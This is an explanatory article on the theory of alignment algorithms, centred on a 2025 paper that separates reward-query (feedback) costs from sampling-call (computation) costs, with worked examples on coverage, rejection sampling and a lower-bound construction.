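# Feedback queries and sampling calls: the statistical and computational costs of alignment algorithms

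## What are the two costs of an alignment algorithm, and why count them separately?

A language model takes a prompt and writes a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, picking each token at random with probabilities that depend on everything before it. Developers first train the model to imitate a large body of text. In a later stage, called alignment or post-training, a person or program judges the model's responses, and an algorithm uses the judgements to make good responses more likely. The program can be a set of tests that runs the model's code or a checker for mathematical proofs.

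An alignment algorithm uses both judgements and responses. In the simplest methods, every response the model writes goes to the judge, so the two can be counted together. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, Conference on Learning Theory, 2025) counts them separately because feedback is often the tighter constraint. Human labels cost money and formal verification can take a lot of computing, while one more response from a model that is already running tends to take little. The size of this gap has to be measured, and it may vanish with a quick automatic checker. A single count would not show whether an algorithm that needs a tenth of the labels but a hundred times the responses is worth using.

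### From prompts to a policy

Theorists describe the model as a policy, π, which gives every possible response y to a prompt x a probability π(y | x). Alignment starts from the base policy, π_ref, where "ref" stands for "reference". An oracle, in this literature, is a black box that answers one kind of question and whose insides the algorithm cannot inspect. The protocol of Foster and colleagues has two of them:

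1. A prompt x arrives, at random, from a fixed distribution of prompts.
2. The algorithm draws responses to x through the sampling oracle, which returns one response per call. (A weak version of this oracle samples only from the base policy, a strong version from any policy the algorithm names.)
3. The algorithm picks some of the responses, possibly none, and sends them to the reward oracle. Each query returns a score between 0 and R_max. The score may be noisy, but its average for a given prompt and response is the true reward r*(x, y), which the algorithm never sees directly.
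4. After the last prompt, the algorithm returns a final policy.

Each choice the algorithm makes may depend on all the scores so far, and it may return to an earlier prompt to get more scores.

T_data is the total number of queries to the reward oracle, and it measures the statistical cost, or how much feedback somebody has to collect. T_comp is the total number of calls to the sampling oracle, and it is a proxy for the computational cost. Suppose an algorithm receives 1,000 prompts, draws 50 responses to each, and queries the reward oracle on two responses per prompt for half of the prompts. Then T_comp is 50,000 and T_data is 1,000.

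A response gives the algorithm information even if it is never scored. The sampling oracle returns each response with its feature vector φ(x, y), a list of d numbers that describes the response. If two responses to a prompt have nearly the same features, then, under an assumption stated below, the algorithm can use a score for one to estimate the score for the other, and save its query for a response unlike any in its records. The method in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) uses unscored responses for another purpose. It takes all its feedback from a fixed set of preference pairs, and uses newly sampled, unscored responses to keep the policy from drifting too far from where it started.

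Labels can replace draws only up to a point, because choosing queries well helps only if the right kind of response has already been sampled. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) starts with a pool of unscored responses and identifies which are most worth labelling. According to its theoretical appendix, if the optimal policy relies on a direction in feature space that the pool does not cover, no labelling strategy can recover that direction from labels alone.

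The algorithm can query the reward oracle on any string, even one it hasn't sampled. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible responses of 100 tokens, far too many for guessing to work. In practice, the algorithm has to draw a response from the sampling oracle before it queries the reward oracle on it.

Much earlier theory has the rater compare two responses instead of scoring one. It usually uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which the rater prefers response y₁ to y₂ with probability exp(r₁)/(exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)), where r₁ and r₂ are the true rewards. Foster and colleagues chose scores because a proof checker evaluates one proof at a time. Changing one fitting step adapts their main algorithm to comparisons, but the bound on T_data then grows by a factor of exp(R_max).

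### What counts as a good policy

High reward is only part of the aim. The final policy should also stay reasonably close to the base policy, and the standard way to express this is a penalty. Let J(π) be the average true reward of the policy's responses. Let KL(π ‖ π_ref) be the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average, over responses that π itself produces, of log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)). It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π puts weight on responses that π_ref rarely gives. The KL-regularised reward is

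J_β(π) = J(π) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The number β > 0 sets how strongly the objective penalizes drift, so a small β lets the policy drift far for a little more reward. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) writes the same objective with 1/β where Foster and colleagues write β.

The policy that maximises J_β has an explicit formula. It takes the base policy and reweights each response by the exponential of its reward divided by β:

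π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r*(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Here Z(x) is the average of exp(r*(x, y)/β) over responses from the base policy, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. The proof takes three lines. Take logarithms and solve for the reward, which gives r*(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x). Substitute this into J_β. The terms with π_ref cancel, leaving

J_β(π) = [average over prompts of β log Z(x)] − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

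The bracket does not depend on π, and the divergence is never negative, so the best choice is π = π*. Any other policy falls short of the optimum by exactly β times its divergence from π*. *PoEM* (2026), which is about predicting the outcome of reinforcement learning from existing policies, uses the same identity.

An alignment algorithm succeeds if the shortfall of its final policy is at most ε, the target error. Because prompts, responses and scores are random, any run can fail, so the algorithm must succeed with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the allowed failure probability. Both costs depend on ε and δ and are written in full as T_data(ε, δ) and T_comp(ε, δ).

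None of this explains how a score for one response could teach an algorithm anything about another. For that it needs some structure, and Foster and colleagues work with about the simplest available, the linear softmax policies. Each policy in this class has a parameter θ, a list of d numbers, and the form

π_θ(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(⟨θ, φ(x, y)⟩/β),

where ⟨θ, φ⟩ multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and the sign ∝ means "in proportion to". Setting θ to zero gives back the base policy. The shape is that of π*, with a weighted sum of features in place of the reward. So if the true reward happens to be such a weighted sum, with weights θ*, then π* is the policy with parameter θ*.

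The assumption that π* belongs to the class goes by the name realisability. It reduces the whole problem to learning d numbers, however many responses there are. It also makes the difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt a linear function of the difference in their features, which is what entitles an algorithm to skip a response that resembles those it has already scored. (Only differences matter, because adding a constant to all rewards for a prompt moves J_β equally for every policy.)

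The class covers models that write token by token and in which training adjusts only the last layer of weights. Real post-training also changes the features, but Foster and colleagues point to some evidence, from Malladi and others, that fine-tuning a whole network behaves roughly as if it were linear in this sense. They offer the class as a starting point for the general case.

### Coverage, and an example with one good answer

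How hard alignment is depends on how far π* lies from the base policy, and the measure that matters most in what follows is the coverage coefficient:

C_cov = the largest value of π*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x) over all prompts and responses.

If C_cov is 50, no response is more than 50 times as likely under the optimal policy as under the base policy. C_cov is a maximum over prompts as well as responses, so a single prompt on which the base policy does badly can determine its value, even if that prompt is rare.

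Suppose there is a single prompt with one good answer. The base policy gives the good answer with probability 0.001 and otherwise gives one of many bad answers. The reward is 1 for the good answer and 0 for the others. With β = 0.1, the good answer has weight 0.001 × exp(10) ≈ 22.03, and the bad answers together have weight 0.999 × exp(0) = 0.999. The optimal policy therefore gives the good answer with probability 22.03/(22.03 + 0.999) ≈ 0.957. This is about 957 times its base probability, so C_cov is about 957. The same calculation for other values of β gives the following:

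| β | Probability of the good answer under π* | C_cov | exp(R_max/β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0073 | 7.3 | 7.4 |
| 0.2 | 0.129 | 129 | 148 |
| 0.1 | 0.957 | 957 | about 22,000 |
| 0.05 | above 0.9999 | 1,000 | about 485 million |

C_cov never exceeds the number in the last column, in this example or any other. By the formula for π*, the ratio π*/π_ref equals exp(r*(x, y)/β)/Z(x). Rewards are at most R_max, so the numerator is at most exp(R_max/β). Rewards are at least 0, so Z(x) is an average of numbers that are all at least 1, and dividing by it cannot make the ratio larger. No probability exceeds 1, so the ratio in this example also cannot exceed 1/0.001 = 1,000, which is the tighter bound when β is small.

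Foster and colleagues informally describe C_cov as the number of responses one must draw from the base policy before a high reward turns up by chance. This description fits well at β = 0.1, where C_cov is 957 and the good answer takes 1,000 draws on average (about 3,000 for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it). At β = 0.5, C_cov drops to 7.3 but the good answer still takes 1,000 draws on average, so the description fits badly.

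The objective explains the difference. With β = 0.5, the penalty on drift is so large that even the optimal policy gives the good answer less than 1 per cent of the time. Its J_β is about 0.003, compared with 0.001 for the base policy, so for any reasonable ε an algorithm can simply return the base policy. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy's J_β is about 0.314 and the base policy's is still 0.001, so returning the base policy falls far short. To come within ε = 0.1 of the optimum, a policy has to give the good answer at least about 47 per cent of the time, and an algorithm can hardly achieve that without having found the answer. C_cov thus tracks how rare a response the objective requires, which can be much less rare than the best response.

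The same example shows that one cost can fall without the other. An algorithm that scores every answer it draws will need about 1,000 scores and 1,000 draws to find the good answer. Suppose there is one feature, equal to 1 for the good answer and 0 for every bad one. An algorithm that reads the feature first can score one bad answer, skip the next several hundred because they have the same feature value, and score again when the value changes. If the scores are free of noise, two queries are enough, so T_data falls from about 1,000 to two while T_comp is unchanged. Foster and colleagues prove that poor coverage must raise T_comp for any algorithm that doesn't request feedback on a sizeable share of all possible responses.

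### Why calls and not seconds

Seconds are a natural unit for timing an existing program, but a poor one for proving that no program could do better. Such a proof has to rule out every possible algorithm, and for most interesting problems nobody knows how to do that.

Arkadi Nemirovski and David Yudin found a way around this in the 1970s, as *Information-Based Complexity, Feedback* (2010) recounts. They studied convex optimisation, the search for the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. Agarwal, Bartlett and colleagues write in *Information-theoretic lower bounds on the oracle complexity of convex optimization* that one obstacle was that such problems do not fit easily into a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer. Nemirovski and Yudin instead let the algorithm get information about the function only by querying an oracle at points it chose, and they counted the queries.

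Nemirovski's (1994) lecture notes, *Information-Based Complexity of Convex Programming*, open with the simple case of minimizing a convex function on an interval. The function takes values between 0 and V, and each call to the oracle returns its value and slope at one point. The method queries the midpoint. If the slope there is positive, the minimum lies to the left, so the method discards the right half. If the slope is negative, it discards the left half. It then repeats this on the half that remains. After log₂(V/ε) calls, rounded up, the function's value at the best point queried is within ε of the minimum. For V = 1 and ε equal to one millionth, this takes 20 calls.

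Nemirovski then shows that every method needs more than log₂(V/ε)/5 − 1 calls in the worst case, so bisection is optimal up to a constant factor. The rule for choosing the next point may be any function of the answers so far, no matter how much arithmetic it takes. The bound still holds because even an infinitely fast algorithm cannot use information it has not obtained through a call.

Michael Kearns brought the same kind of accounting to machine learning in *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning from Statistical Queries*, which appeared as a conference paper in the early 1990s and in a journal in 1998. In his model, the learner cannot look at individual labelled examples. It can only ask what fraction of examples has some property, and the oracle answers to within a tolerance that the learner sets. Kearns restricted the work between calls more than Nemirovski did. An efficient learner in his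 model must ask about properties that are quick to evaluate and set tolerances that are not too fine. He proved that no efficient learner of this kind can learn the parity functions, which report whether the number of 1s among certain bits is odd or even, even though they are easy to learn from ordinary noise-free examples.

Lower bounds like Kearns's apply only to algorithms that get their information in the way the bound assumes. *Noise-tolerant learning, the parity problem, and the Statistical Query model* (Blum, Kalai and Wasserman, 2003) gives an efficient algorithm for learning a restricted class of parity functions even when some of the labels are wrong, although algorithms limited to statistical queries provably cannot learn that class. Kearns's bound doesn't apply to this algorithm because it looks at individual examples. Likewise, a lower bound on T_comp applies only to algorithms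 that treat the language model as a source of samples and features. It would not apply to an algorithm that could read something useful directly from the weights, if one exists.

Counting calls to two oracles separately also has a precedent in optimisation. *Oracle Complexity Separation in Convex Optimization* (2020) treats objectives that are the sum of two functions and counts the oracle calls for each function separately, which is useful when a call for one takes much more computation than a call for the other.

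All of these results depend on a choice of oracle. In reinforcement learning, where an algorithm learns by acting and collecting rewards, theorists often call a method efficient if it is fast apart from its calls to some oracle that solves an optimisation problem. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2024), in *Exploration is Harder than Prediction*, criticise the choice of oracle as typically ad hoc. Almost every new algorithm in the area they study comes with its own set of oracles, which leaves little basis for comparing them.

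Rohatgi is an author of both papers, and the sampling oracle seems to be a response to the complaint. Language models already produce responses to prompts, so the weak version of the oracle assumes almost nothing. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) later adopted this way of counting. It proves a lower bound in what it calls the "sample-and-evaluate" model, where an algorithm may only request generations from π_ref and evaluations of the reward.

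T_comp keeps these proofs clean but ignores everything between calls, including gradient steps and memory use. The standard cautionary example from optimisation is the centre-of-gravity method, which needs very few oracle calls. *Iteration Complexity of Oblivious First-Order Algorithms* points out that the work inside each step grows so quickly with the number of dimensions that the method is impractical for large problems.

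A lower bound on T_comp is also a lower bound on running time, since every call takes some time. But a small T_comp doesn't guarantee a short running time, because the algorithm also does work outside these calls. Anyone who claims an efficient algorithm has to account for that work separately. Foster and colleagues do this for their algorithm, where the remaining work consists of least-squares fits, inverting a d × d matrix, and some inner products.

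The count of sampling calls also ignores response length, which is a large omission for language models. A response of 10,000 tokens counts as one call, and so does a response of ten. For models that generate text token by token, Foster and colleagues instead count single-token draws, so a response of H tokens counts as H calls.

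## What do the strong and the weak sampling oracle let an algorithm do?

A bound on T_comp means little until it is clear what one call can do. Foster and colleagues settle this in their Definition 2.1. Before the first prompt arrives, the algorithm knows the set of possible prompts, the set of possible responses and the set Θ of permitted parameters. It does not know the base policy π_ref or the feature map φ, and it can learn about them only by calling one of two oracles:

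- Strong oracle: the algorithm submits a prompt x and a parameter θ from Θ. It receives one response y, sampled from π_θ(· | x), and the feature vector φ(x, y).
- Weak oracle: the algorithm submits a prompt x. It receives one response y, sampled from π_ref(· | x), and the feature vector φ(x, y).

Neither oracle returns probabilities, or the features of a response it has not just produced.

The features have to stay hidden because an algorithm that knew φ in advance could search the whole set of responses on its own and send the ones with the most useful features to the reward oracle. Its T_comp would be zero, however long the search took. The rule is slightly stricter than practice, since anyone who has the network can feed it a string of their own choosing and read off the features. Definition 2.1 also excludes a simpler version of Foster and colleagues' main algorithm, which compares every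 response with one fixed "anchor" response and therefore needs the anchor's features for every prompt.

What the features do allow is a comparison of two responses to the same prompt. From the formula for the linear softmax policies,

β log(π_θ(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) − β log(π_θ(y′ | x)/π_ref(y′ | x)) = ⟨θ, φ(x, y) − φ(x, y′)⟩,

because the normalising constant is the same for both responses and cancels. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular training method, fits exactly this quantity to the judgements. Its online version therefore runs within the framework. At each prompt it fits θ to all the scores so far, draws two responses from π_θ with the strong oracle and gets a score for each. That makes two sampling calls and two reward queries per prompt, so T_comp equals T_data.

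### Why the bounds use one oracle and the algorithms the other

Setting θ to zero turns the strong oracle into the weak one, so any algorithm written for the weak oracle runs unchanged on the strong one, with the same number of calls. If no algorithm can succeed with fewer than 1,000 strong calls, none can succeed with fewer than 1,000 weak calls either, so a lower bound against the strong oracle applies to both. An algorithm is more useful if it needs only the weak oracle, because anyone who can sample from the base policy can run it. Foster and colleagues prove their lower bounds against the strong oracle and design their algorithms for the weak one, which is the harder choice in both cases.

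*On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (2026) gives lower bounds that hold for every sampling strategy limited to two operations: drawing the next token from the base model after any prefix, and querying a reward model on prefixes. The bounds don't cover algorithms that can also change the model's parameters and sample again.

### Imitating the strong oracle by rejection sampling

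An algorithm with only the weak oracle can still produce responses from π_θ, if it is willing to throw most of its draws away. Suppose it knew the ratio π_θ(y | x)/π_ref(y | x) for each response, and a number M at least as large as the largest of these ratios. It could then draw y from the base policy and accept it with probability equal to its ratio divided by M. The chance of drawing and accepting a particular y is

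π_ref(y | x) · (π_θ(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) / M = π_θ(y | x)/M.

The chance of drawing and accepting a response y is proportional to π_θ(y | x), so an accepted response has exactly the distribution π_θ. Each draw is accepted with probability 1/M, so the algorithm needs M draws on average. If M were too small, the rule would give the responses with the largest ratios acceptance probabilities above one, and those responses would appear too rarely in the output.

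The ratio contains the normalising constant Z(x), which the algorithm doesn't know, so Foster and colleagues' SoftmaxSampler procedure estimates it first. The procedure takes any function f(x, y), for example ⟨θ, φ(x, y)⟩, and aims to sample from the policy π_f proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp(f(x, y)/β). It also takes M and a failure probability δ, which here applies to a single use of the sampler.

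1. Set N = 4M · log(4/δ), with the natural logarithm.
2. Draw N responses from the base policy and average exp(f(x, y)/β) over them. Call the average Ẑ.
3. Draw up to N more responses. Accept each with probability exp(f(x, y)/β)/(ẐM), and return the first one accepted.
4. If all N attempts fail, return one more draw from the base policy.

Let C be the largest ratio of π_f to π_ref for the given prompt. If M is at least 4C, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the returned response is an exact sample from π_f. The algorithm makes at most 2N + 1 = 8M · log(4/δ) + 1 calls.

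The condition M ≥ 4C includes a factor of four to allow for error in Ẑ. With probability at least 1 − δ/2, Ẑ lies between Z/4 and 2Z. Dividing by ẐM instead of ZM has the same effect as ordinary rejection sampling with M replaced by MẐ/Z, which then lies between M/4 and 2M. This value must be at least C even when it is as low as M/4, so M must be at least 4C. If it is as high as 2M, the sampler accepts only one draw in 2M on average, but N attempts are still enough to get an acceptance with probability at least 1 − δ/2.

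In the example with one good answer, which the base policy gives with probability 0.001, suppose β = 0.1. The largest ratio for the optimal policy is then about 957, so M is 3,828. With δ = 0.01, log(4/δ) is about 5.99, and the bound is about 183,000 calls for a single response.

The sampler always uses half of that budget to estimate Ẑ. The other half is an upper limit that it seldom approaches, because it accepts about one draw in 3,828, so a typical run takes about 96,000 calls. The good answer has usually appeared about 92 times by the time the sampler starts accepting draws. The extra draws therefore serve to get the proportions right, so that the sampler returns the good answer in 95.7 per cent of cases and a bad one in the rest. For further responses to the same prompt, it could reuse Ẑ and need only about 3,800 calls each, whereas an algorithm with the strong oracle that already had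 θ* would need one.

M is also an input, so the algorithm needs an upper bound on C before it starts. For the optimal policy, exp(R_max/β) is always a valid bound, but here it is about 22,000. If the algorithm had no tighter bound to use, its maximum would be about 4.2 million calls instead of 183,000.

### A wrong parameter can cost far more than the right one

An algorithm that is still learning has only an estimate of θ*, and it needs to sample responses from the policy for that estimate. Foster and colleagues point out that the largest ratio for an arbitrary parameter can be much larger than C_cov, the largest ratio for the optimal policy.

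To see how, add a third kind of answer to the example, a string of gibberish that the base policy produces once in a million draws and that earns no reward. Use two features. The good answer has features (1, 0), the gibberish has (0, 1) and every other answer has (0, 0). The true parameter is θ* = (1, 0), which ignores the second feature, so the gibberish stays as rare under the optimal policy as its zero reward deserves. Now suppose the algorithm has never scored the gibberish and its estimate happens to put weight on the second feature. With β = 0.1 and δ = 0.01 as before, the costs of one response are:

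| Parameter | Largest ratio to the base policy | Ceiling on weak calls |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the true one | 957 | 183,000 |
| (0, 1) | about 21,600 | 4.1 million |
| (0, 2) | about 998,000 | 191 million |

The ratio for the optimal policy is bounded because rewards are bounded. An estimated reward need not respect that bound, and it can be huge for a response the algorithm has no data on. The ratio for a policy based on the estimate is then limited in general only by B, which is Foster and colleagues' bound on the length of θ, and by how rare the response is. Wild estimates are most likely when the algorithm has little data. Their main algorithm avoids this problem by using truncated policies, which disregard the estimated reward wherever the data are too thin to support it.

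### Why the strong oracle does not suit token-by-token models

The strong oracle is a rather odd assumption for a language model, because a linear softmax policy reweights complete responses and normalises over all of them at once, whereas a language model normalises only over the vocabulary, one token at a time.

Foster and colleagues therefore define a second class of policies for models of this kind. At each position h, a policy in this class has a parameter θ_h and a feature vector φ_h for the text so far. It multiplies the base probability of each candidate token by exp(⟨θ_h, φ_h⟩/β) and normalises over the vocabulary. This describes a standard language model in which training adjusts only the last layer. By Proposition H.1, a policy in the first class may have no counterpart in the second, whatever values the θ_h take, even when the weight of a whole response is the product of the weights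 at each position.

An example with two-token responses shows the problem. Let each token be 0 or 1, and let the base policy choose each independently with equal probability. The response 11 has reward 1 and the others have reward 0. The feature is always 0 at the first position. At the second, it is 1 for the response 11 and 0 otherwise. With β = 0.5, the optimal policy over whole responses produces 11 with probability 0.71 and starts with a 1 with probability 0.81, compared with 0.5 under the base policy. A token-level policy can't match this. Because its first feature is always 0, its first token is 1 with probability 0.5 whatever the value of θ_1, so the probability of 11 can never exceed 0.5.

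A better first feature would fix this small example, but in general the right weight for a first token depends on everything that might follow it. The weight is exp(value/β), where the value includes β times the logarithm of the average of exp(future reward/β) over the base policy's continuations. The optimal policy can always be written token by token using such values. However, it belongs to the second class only if the values at each position are linear in the features, up to a shift shared by all candidate tokens, and the logarithm of an average of exponentials need not be linear.

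So even an algorithm that can set the last layer of a language model at will, and sample from the result, may be unable to answer a strong call about whole responses. This doesn't weaken a lower bound, because a limit on algorithms with an unrealistically generous oracle also applies to algorithms with a realistic one. But relying on strong calls would be a serious defect in an algorithm. A weak call can be answered by sampling a response of H tokens from the base policy, one token at a time.

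### What if the oracle also returned probabilities?

Language models compute a probability for every token they produce, so it seems wasteful to withhold these probabilities from the algorithm. Foster and colleagues sketch an alternative in their Definition B.1, where the algorithm submits a prompt x and a parameter θ, as with the strong oracle, but receives a response y and log π_θ(y | x) instead of the features. They consider this interface more natural for nonlinear policies, which may have no feature vector to return. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) had already counted "sample-and-evaluate" queries to a base model in studying how to improve a model without new feedback.

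Foster and colleagues don't prove bounds for the oracle in Definition B.1. They expect lower bounds to be harder to prove, because log-probabilities may carry more information than features do. They also expect algorithms to need further assumptions. For example, it isn't clear that an algorithm could minimise the DPO objective efficiently with this oracle, and it might need another one.

The example with one good answer gives an idea of how much a probability can reveal. Let there be a single bad answer, with all its features equal to zero. Let the features of the good answer be θ* itself, an unknown list of d numbers with length 1. Under π_θ the bad answer then has probability

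0.999 / (0.999 + 0.001 · exp(⟨θ, θ*⟩/β)).

An algorithm that receives the bad answer and this number can solve for ⟨θ, θ*⟩ without ever receiving the good answer. One call with θ = 0 gives the 0.999. A call with θ = (1, 0, …, 0) then gives the first entry of θ*, a call with θ = (0, 1, 0, …, 0) gives the second, and after d + 1 calls the algorithm has computed all of θ*. It can then sample a response from π_θ*, which is the good answer 96 per cent of the time. Under Definition 2.1, each of the d + 1 calls would most likely have returned the bad answer and a row of zeros.

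The hard case in Foster and colleagues' lower-bound proof is of this kind, so their proof does not carry over to Definition B.1 as it stands, though a proof with a different hard case might. The trick also requires precise numbers. With d = 100 and β = 0.1, a typical entry of θ* is about 0.1 and changes the probability of the bad answer by less than 0.2 percentage points. The trick works only if the algorithm can choose θ, because the probability of the bad answer under the base policy does not depend on θ*.

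*The Role of Generator Access in Autoregressive Post-Training* (2026) argues that access to the generator is "part of the computational problem". It finds that a difference in access is enough to create an exponential gap for post-training with KL-regularised rewards on finished responses.

*Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models* (2026) measures how much exact logits, the raw scores from which a model computes its next-token probabilities, help with a different task. The task is to estimate the total variation distance between two models (half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities). On a synthetic problem, the same estimator needs roughly 600 times as many queries to reach a typical error of 0.05 when it gets only samples instead of exact logits. The gap widens as the target gets stricter, because halving the error takes four times as many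 queries with exact logits and, judging by the fitted slope of −0.32, almost nine times as many with samples. The factor of 600 is specific to that problem and is weak evidence about alignment, but the reason for the gap is general. Estimating a probability of 0.001 to within 10 per cent by counting how often the token turns up takes about 100,000 draws, whereas an exact logit oracle gives the probability directly.

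*Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) gives an algorithm that learns a model from samples and approximate logits. The number of queries it needs grows polynomially with vocabulary size.

Even the weak oracle gives an algorithm some information about probabilities. A variant of SoftmaxSampler returns exp(f(x, y)/β)/Ẑ along with the response, as an estimate of the ratio π_f(y | x)/π_ref(y | x). This estimate is guaranteed to be within a factor of about two if M is at least 4C², whereas sampling alone needed only 4C. For C = 957, the ceiling rises to about 176 million calls. This is very cautious for the example, where the 92 or so good answers in an ordinary run already give Ẑ to within about 10 per cent, but a worst-case guarantee must also hold for less favourable rewards.

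### Oracles that return the best response

Much of the earlier theory on large response sets studied contextual bandits, where an algorithm sees a context, picks an action and learns only that action's reward. Alignment is a problem of this kind, with prompts as contexts and responses as actions. When there are too many actions to list, a common assumption in this work is an optimisation oracle rather than a sampling oracle. The algorithm submits x and θ, and the oracle returns the response y with the largest ⟨θ, φ(x, y)⟩.

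Zhu's dissertation, *Interactive Machine Learning* (2023), gives contextual bandit algorithms whose computational requirements do not depend on the number of actions, and tests them on datasets with millions of actions. One set of algorithms relies on a linear structure like the one used here. For actions without such structure, Zhu measures the algorithm against a smoothed benchmark, which is easier to match than the single best action.

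In the example with a single feature, equal to 1 for the good answer and 0 for every other, an optimisation oracle would make coverage irrelevant. The algorithm would submit θ = 1 and get the good answer on the first call, whether the base policy produces it once in a thousand draws or once in a trillion. A language model does not provide such an oracle. Picking the most likely token at every step is easy, but it may not produce the most likely response, let alone the one with the largest ⟨θ, φ(x, y)⟩ among 10^470 candidates.

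The strong sampling oracle comes closer to an optimisation oracle, because a longer θ concentrates π_θ on the responses that an optimisation oracle would return. If θ could be arbitrarily long, the two oracles would become hard to distinguish. The limit B on the length of θ prevents this, because a response that is rare enough under the base policy stays rare under every permitted θ.

An optimisation oracle can't replace sampling either, because it can return the same response every time and doesn't account for how likely the base policy was to produce it. The KL penalty in the objective depends on that probability. Foster and colleagues note that the two kinds of oracle are equivalent, up to polynomial factors, when the feature vectors of the possible responses form a convex set, meaning that the set contains every point on the line segment between any two of its members. A language model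 has finitely many responses up to a given length, so their feature vectors form a finite set, which is not convex unless all the vectors are equal.

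## Why must every algorithm pay for poor coverage in sampling calls?

An algorithm with the strong oracle can choose a parameter θ that makes good responses common and sample from π_θ instead of the base policy. If the base policy gives the best response once in 10,000 draws, sampling with the right θ can produce it on the first call. But the algorithm has to find that θ first, and Theorem 2.1 of Foster and colleagues shows that, in the worst case, the search takes about as many calls as drawing from the base policy until that response appears.

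### The theorem and its three terms

Fix two numbers, C* and Y, both at least 2. Suppose an algorithm comes within ε of the optimum, with probability at least 1 − δ, on every alignment problem that meets these conditions:

1. The set Θ of permitted parameters is the unit ball, which contains every list of d numbers with length at most 1.
2. The optimal policy is a linear softmax policy with a parameter in Θ. Feature vectors have length at most 1, and the true rewards of two responses to the same prompt differ by at most 1.
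3. The coverage coefficient C_cov is at most C*.
4. There are at most Y possible responses.

Then either T_data is at least Y/8, or T_comp, counted in strong calls, is at least a constant times

min{exp(β²d/2), exp(1/(2β)), C*}.

The constant is the same for all values of β, d, C* and Y. The proof sets ε = δ = 1/4. The result also holds for every stricter target, because an algorithm within 0.01 of the optimum is also within 1/4 of it. It does not hold for much looser targets such as ε = 1, which an algorithm can meet by returning the base policy without making any calls.

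The first alternative, T_data ≥ Y/8, describes an algorithm that guesses strings and asks the reward oracle about them until it has tried a good part of all possible responses. This is feasible for a multiple-choice question but hopeless for free text. For any algorithm with a realistic amount of feedback, the bound on T_comp therefore applies, and its size depends on which of the three terms is smallest:

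| β | d | C* | exp(β²d/2) | exp(1/(2β)) | Smallest term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 8,000 | 10,000 | 22,026 | 22,026 | 10,000 |
| 0.05 | 8,000 | 1,000,000 | 22,026 | 22,026 | 22,026 |
| 0.05 | 2,000 | 10,000 | 12 | 22,026 | 12 |
| 0.1 | 8,000 | 10,000 | about 2 × 10^17 | 148 | 148 |

C* is the number of draws from the base policy needed for the good response to appear. The term exp(β²d/2) reflects the difficulty of guessing a useful θ, which is low when there are few dimensions to search. The term exp(1/(2β)) reflects the KL penalty, which makes very rare responses not worth finding. If d is at least β⁻³, then exp(β²d/2) is at least exp(1/(2β)), so the bound reduces to min{exp(1/(2β)), C*}.

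In their introduction, Foster and colleagues state the result informally with exp(R_max/β), the upper bound on C_cov for any problem, whereas the theorem uses exp(1/(2β)). When R_max = 1, the theorem's term is the square root of that bound. At β = 0.05, the bound is about 485 million and its square root is about 22,000.

### A problem with one hidden response

To prove the bound, Foster and colleagues construct a family of problems with a single prompt and Y possible responses. One response, written 0, is a null response that earns nothing. From the other Y − 1 they pick one at random, y*, to be the good response. They also pick a random direction θ* on the unit sphere in d dimensions. The rest of the problem follows from these two choices:

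- The base policy gives y* with probability p₀, which is the larger of 1/C* and exp(−1/(2β)). Otherwise it gives the null response. It never gives any of the remaining Y − 2 responses.
- The features of y* are θ* itself. Every other response has features equal to zero.
- The reward is 1 for y* and 0 for everything else, without noise.

Since θ* has length 1, the reward of each response equals ⟨θ*, φ⟩, and the optimal policy is the linear softmax policy with parameter θ*. The optimal policy makes each response at most 1/p₀ times as likely as the base policy does, and 1/p₀ is at most C*. The problem therefore meets all the conditions of the theorem. The Y − 2 responses that the base policy never gives are decoys. Without them, an algorithm could find y* by querying the reward oracle on the few responses it had not yet seen.

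An algorithm may know everything about this construction except y* and θ*, and it may do unlimited computation between calls.

The lower limit of exp(−1/(2β)) on p₀ keeps the hidden response worth finding. The KL-regularised reward of the optimal policy is

J_β(π*) = β log(1 − p₀ + p₀ · exp(1/β)) ≥ 1 − β log(1/p₀) ≥ 1/2.

Without the limit, the problem could become trivial. At β = 0.1 and p₀ = 1/10,000, the optimal policy has a value of only about 0.12, so the base policy already meets a target of 1/4. This is why the last row of the table has a bound of 148 even though C* is 10,000.

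The factor of one half in the exponent comes from that target. If ε is 0.05, the optimal policy need only have value 0.1, so y* can be as rare as exp(−0.9/β). With a somewhat larger d and Y, the same argument gives exp(0.9/β) instead of exp(1/(2β)), so the informal version of the theorem is nearly correct for small ε.

### Running the algorithm blind

Suppose an algorithm makes fewer than Y/8 reward queries. (We can leave out the cases β > 1/2 and Y < 9, where the theorem is nearly trivial.) Suppose also that a second copy of the algorithm receives a null answer to every query. The sampling oracle always returns the response 0 with features of zero, and the reward oracle always returns a score of 0.

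Nothing the blind copy receives depends on y*, so its final policy gives y* with an average probability of at most 1/(Y − 1), which is at most 1/8. This probability can therefore reach 1/4 in at most half of all cases. The copy succeeds only if it does, because the optimal policy is worth at least 1/2 and a policy that gives y* with probability q is worth at most q. The blind copy thus succeeds with probability at most 1/2, while the real algorithm must succeed with probability at least 3/4.

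If both copies use the same coin flips, they behave identically until the real one gets a non-null answer. Adapting to null answers doesn't help the algorithm, even though each one makes some values of θ* slightly less likely, because the blind copy adapts in the same way. As long as every answer is null, each question depends only on earlier null answers and coin flips, so the whole list of questions could have been written down before anyone chose y* and θ*.

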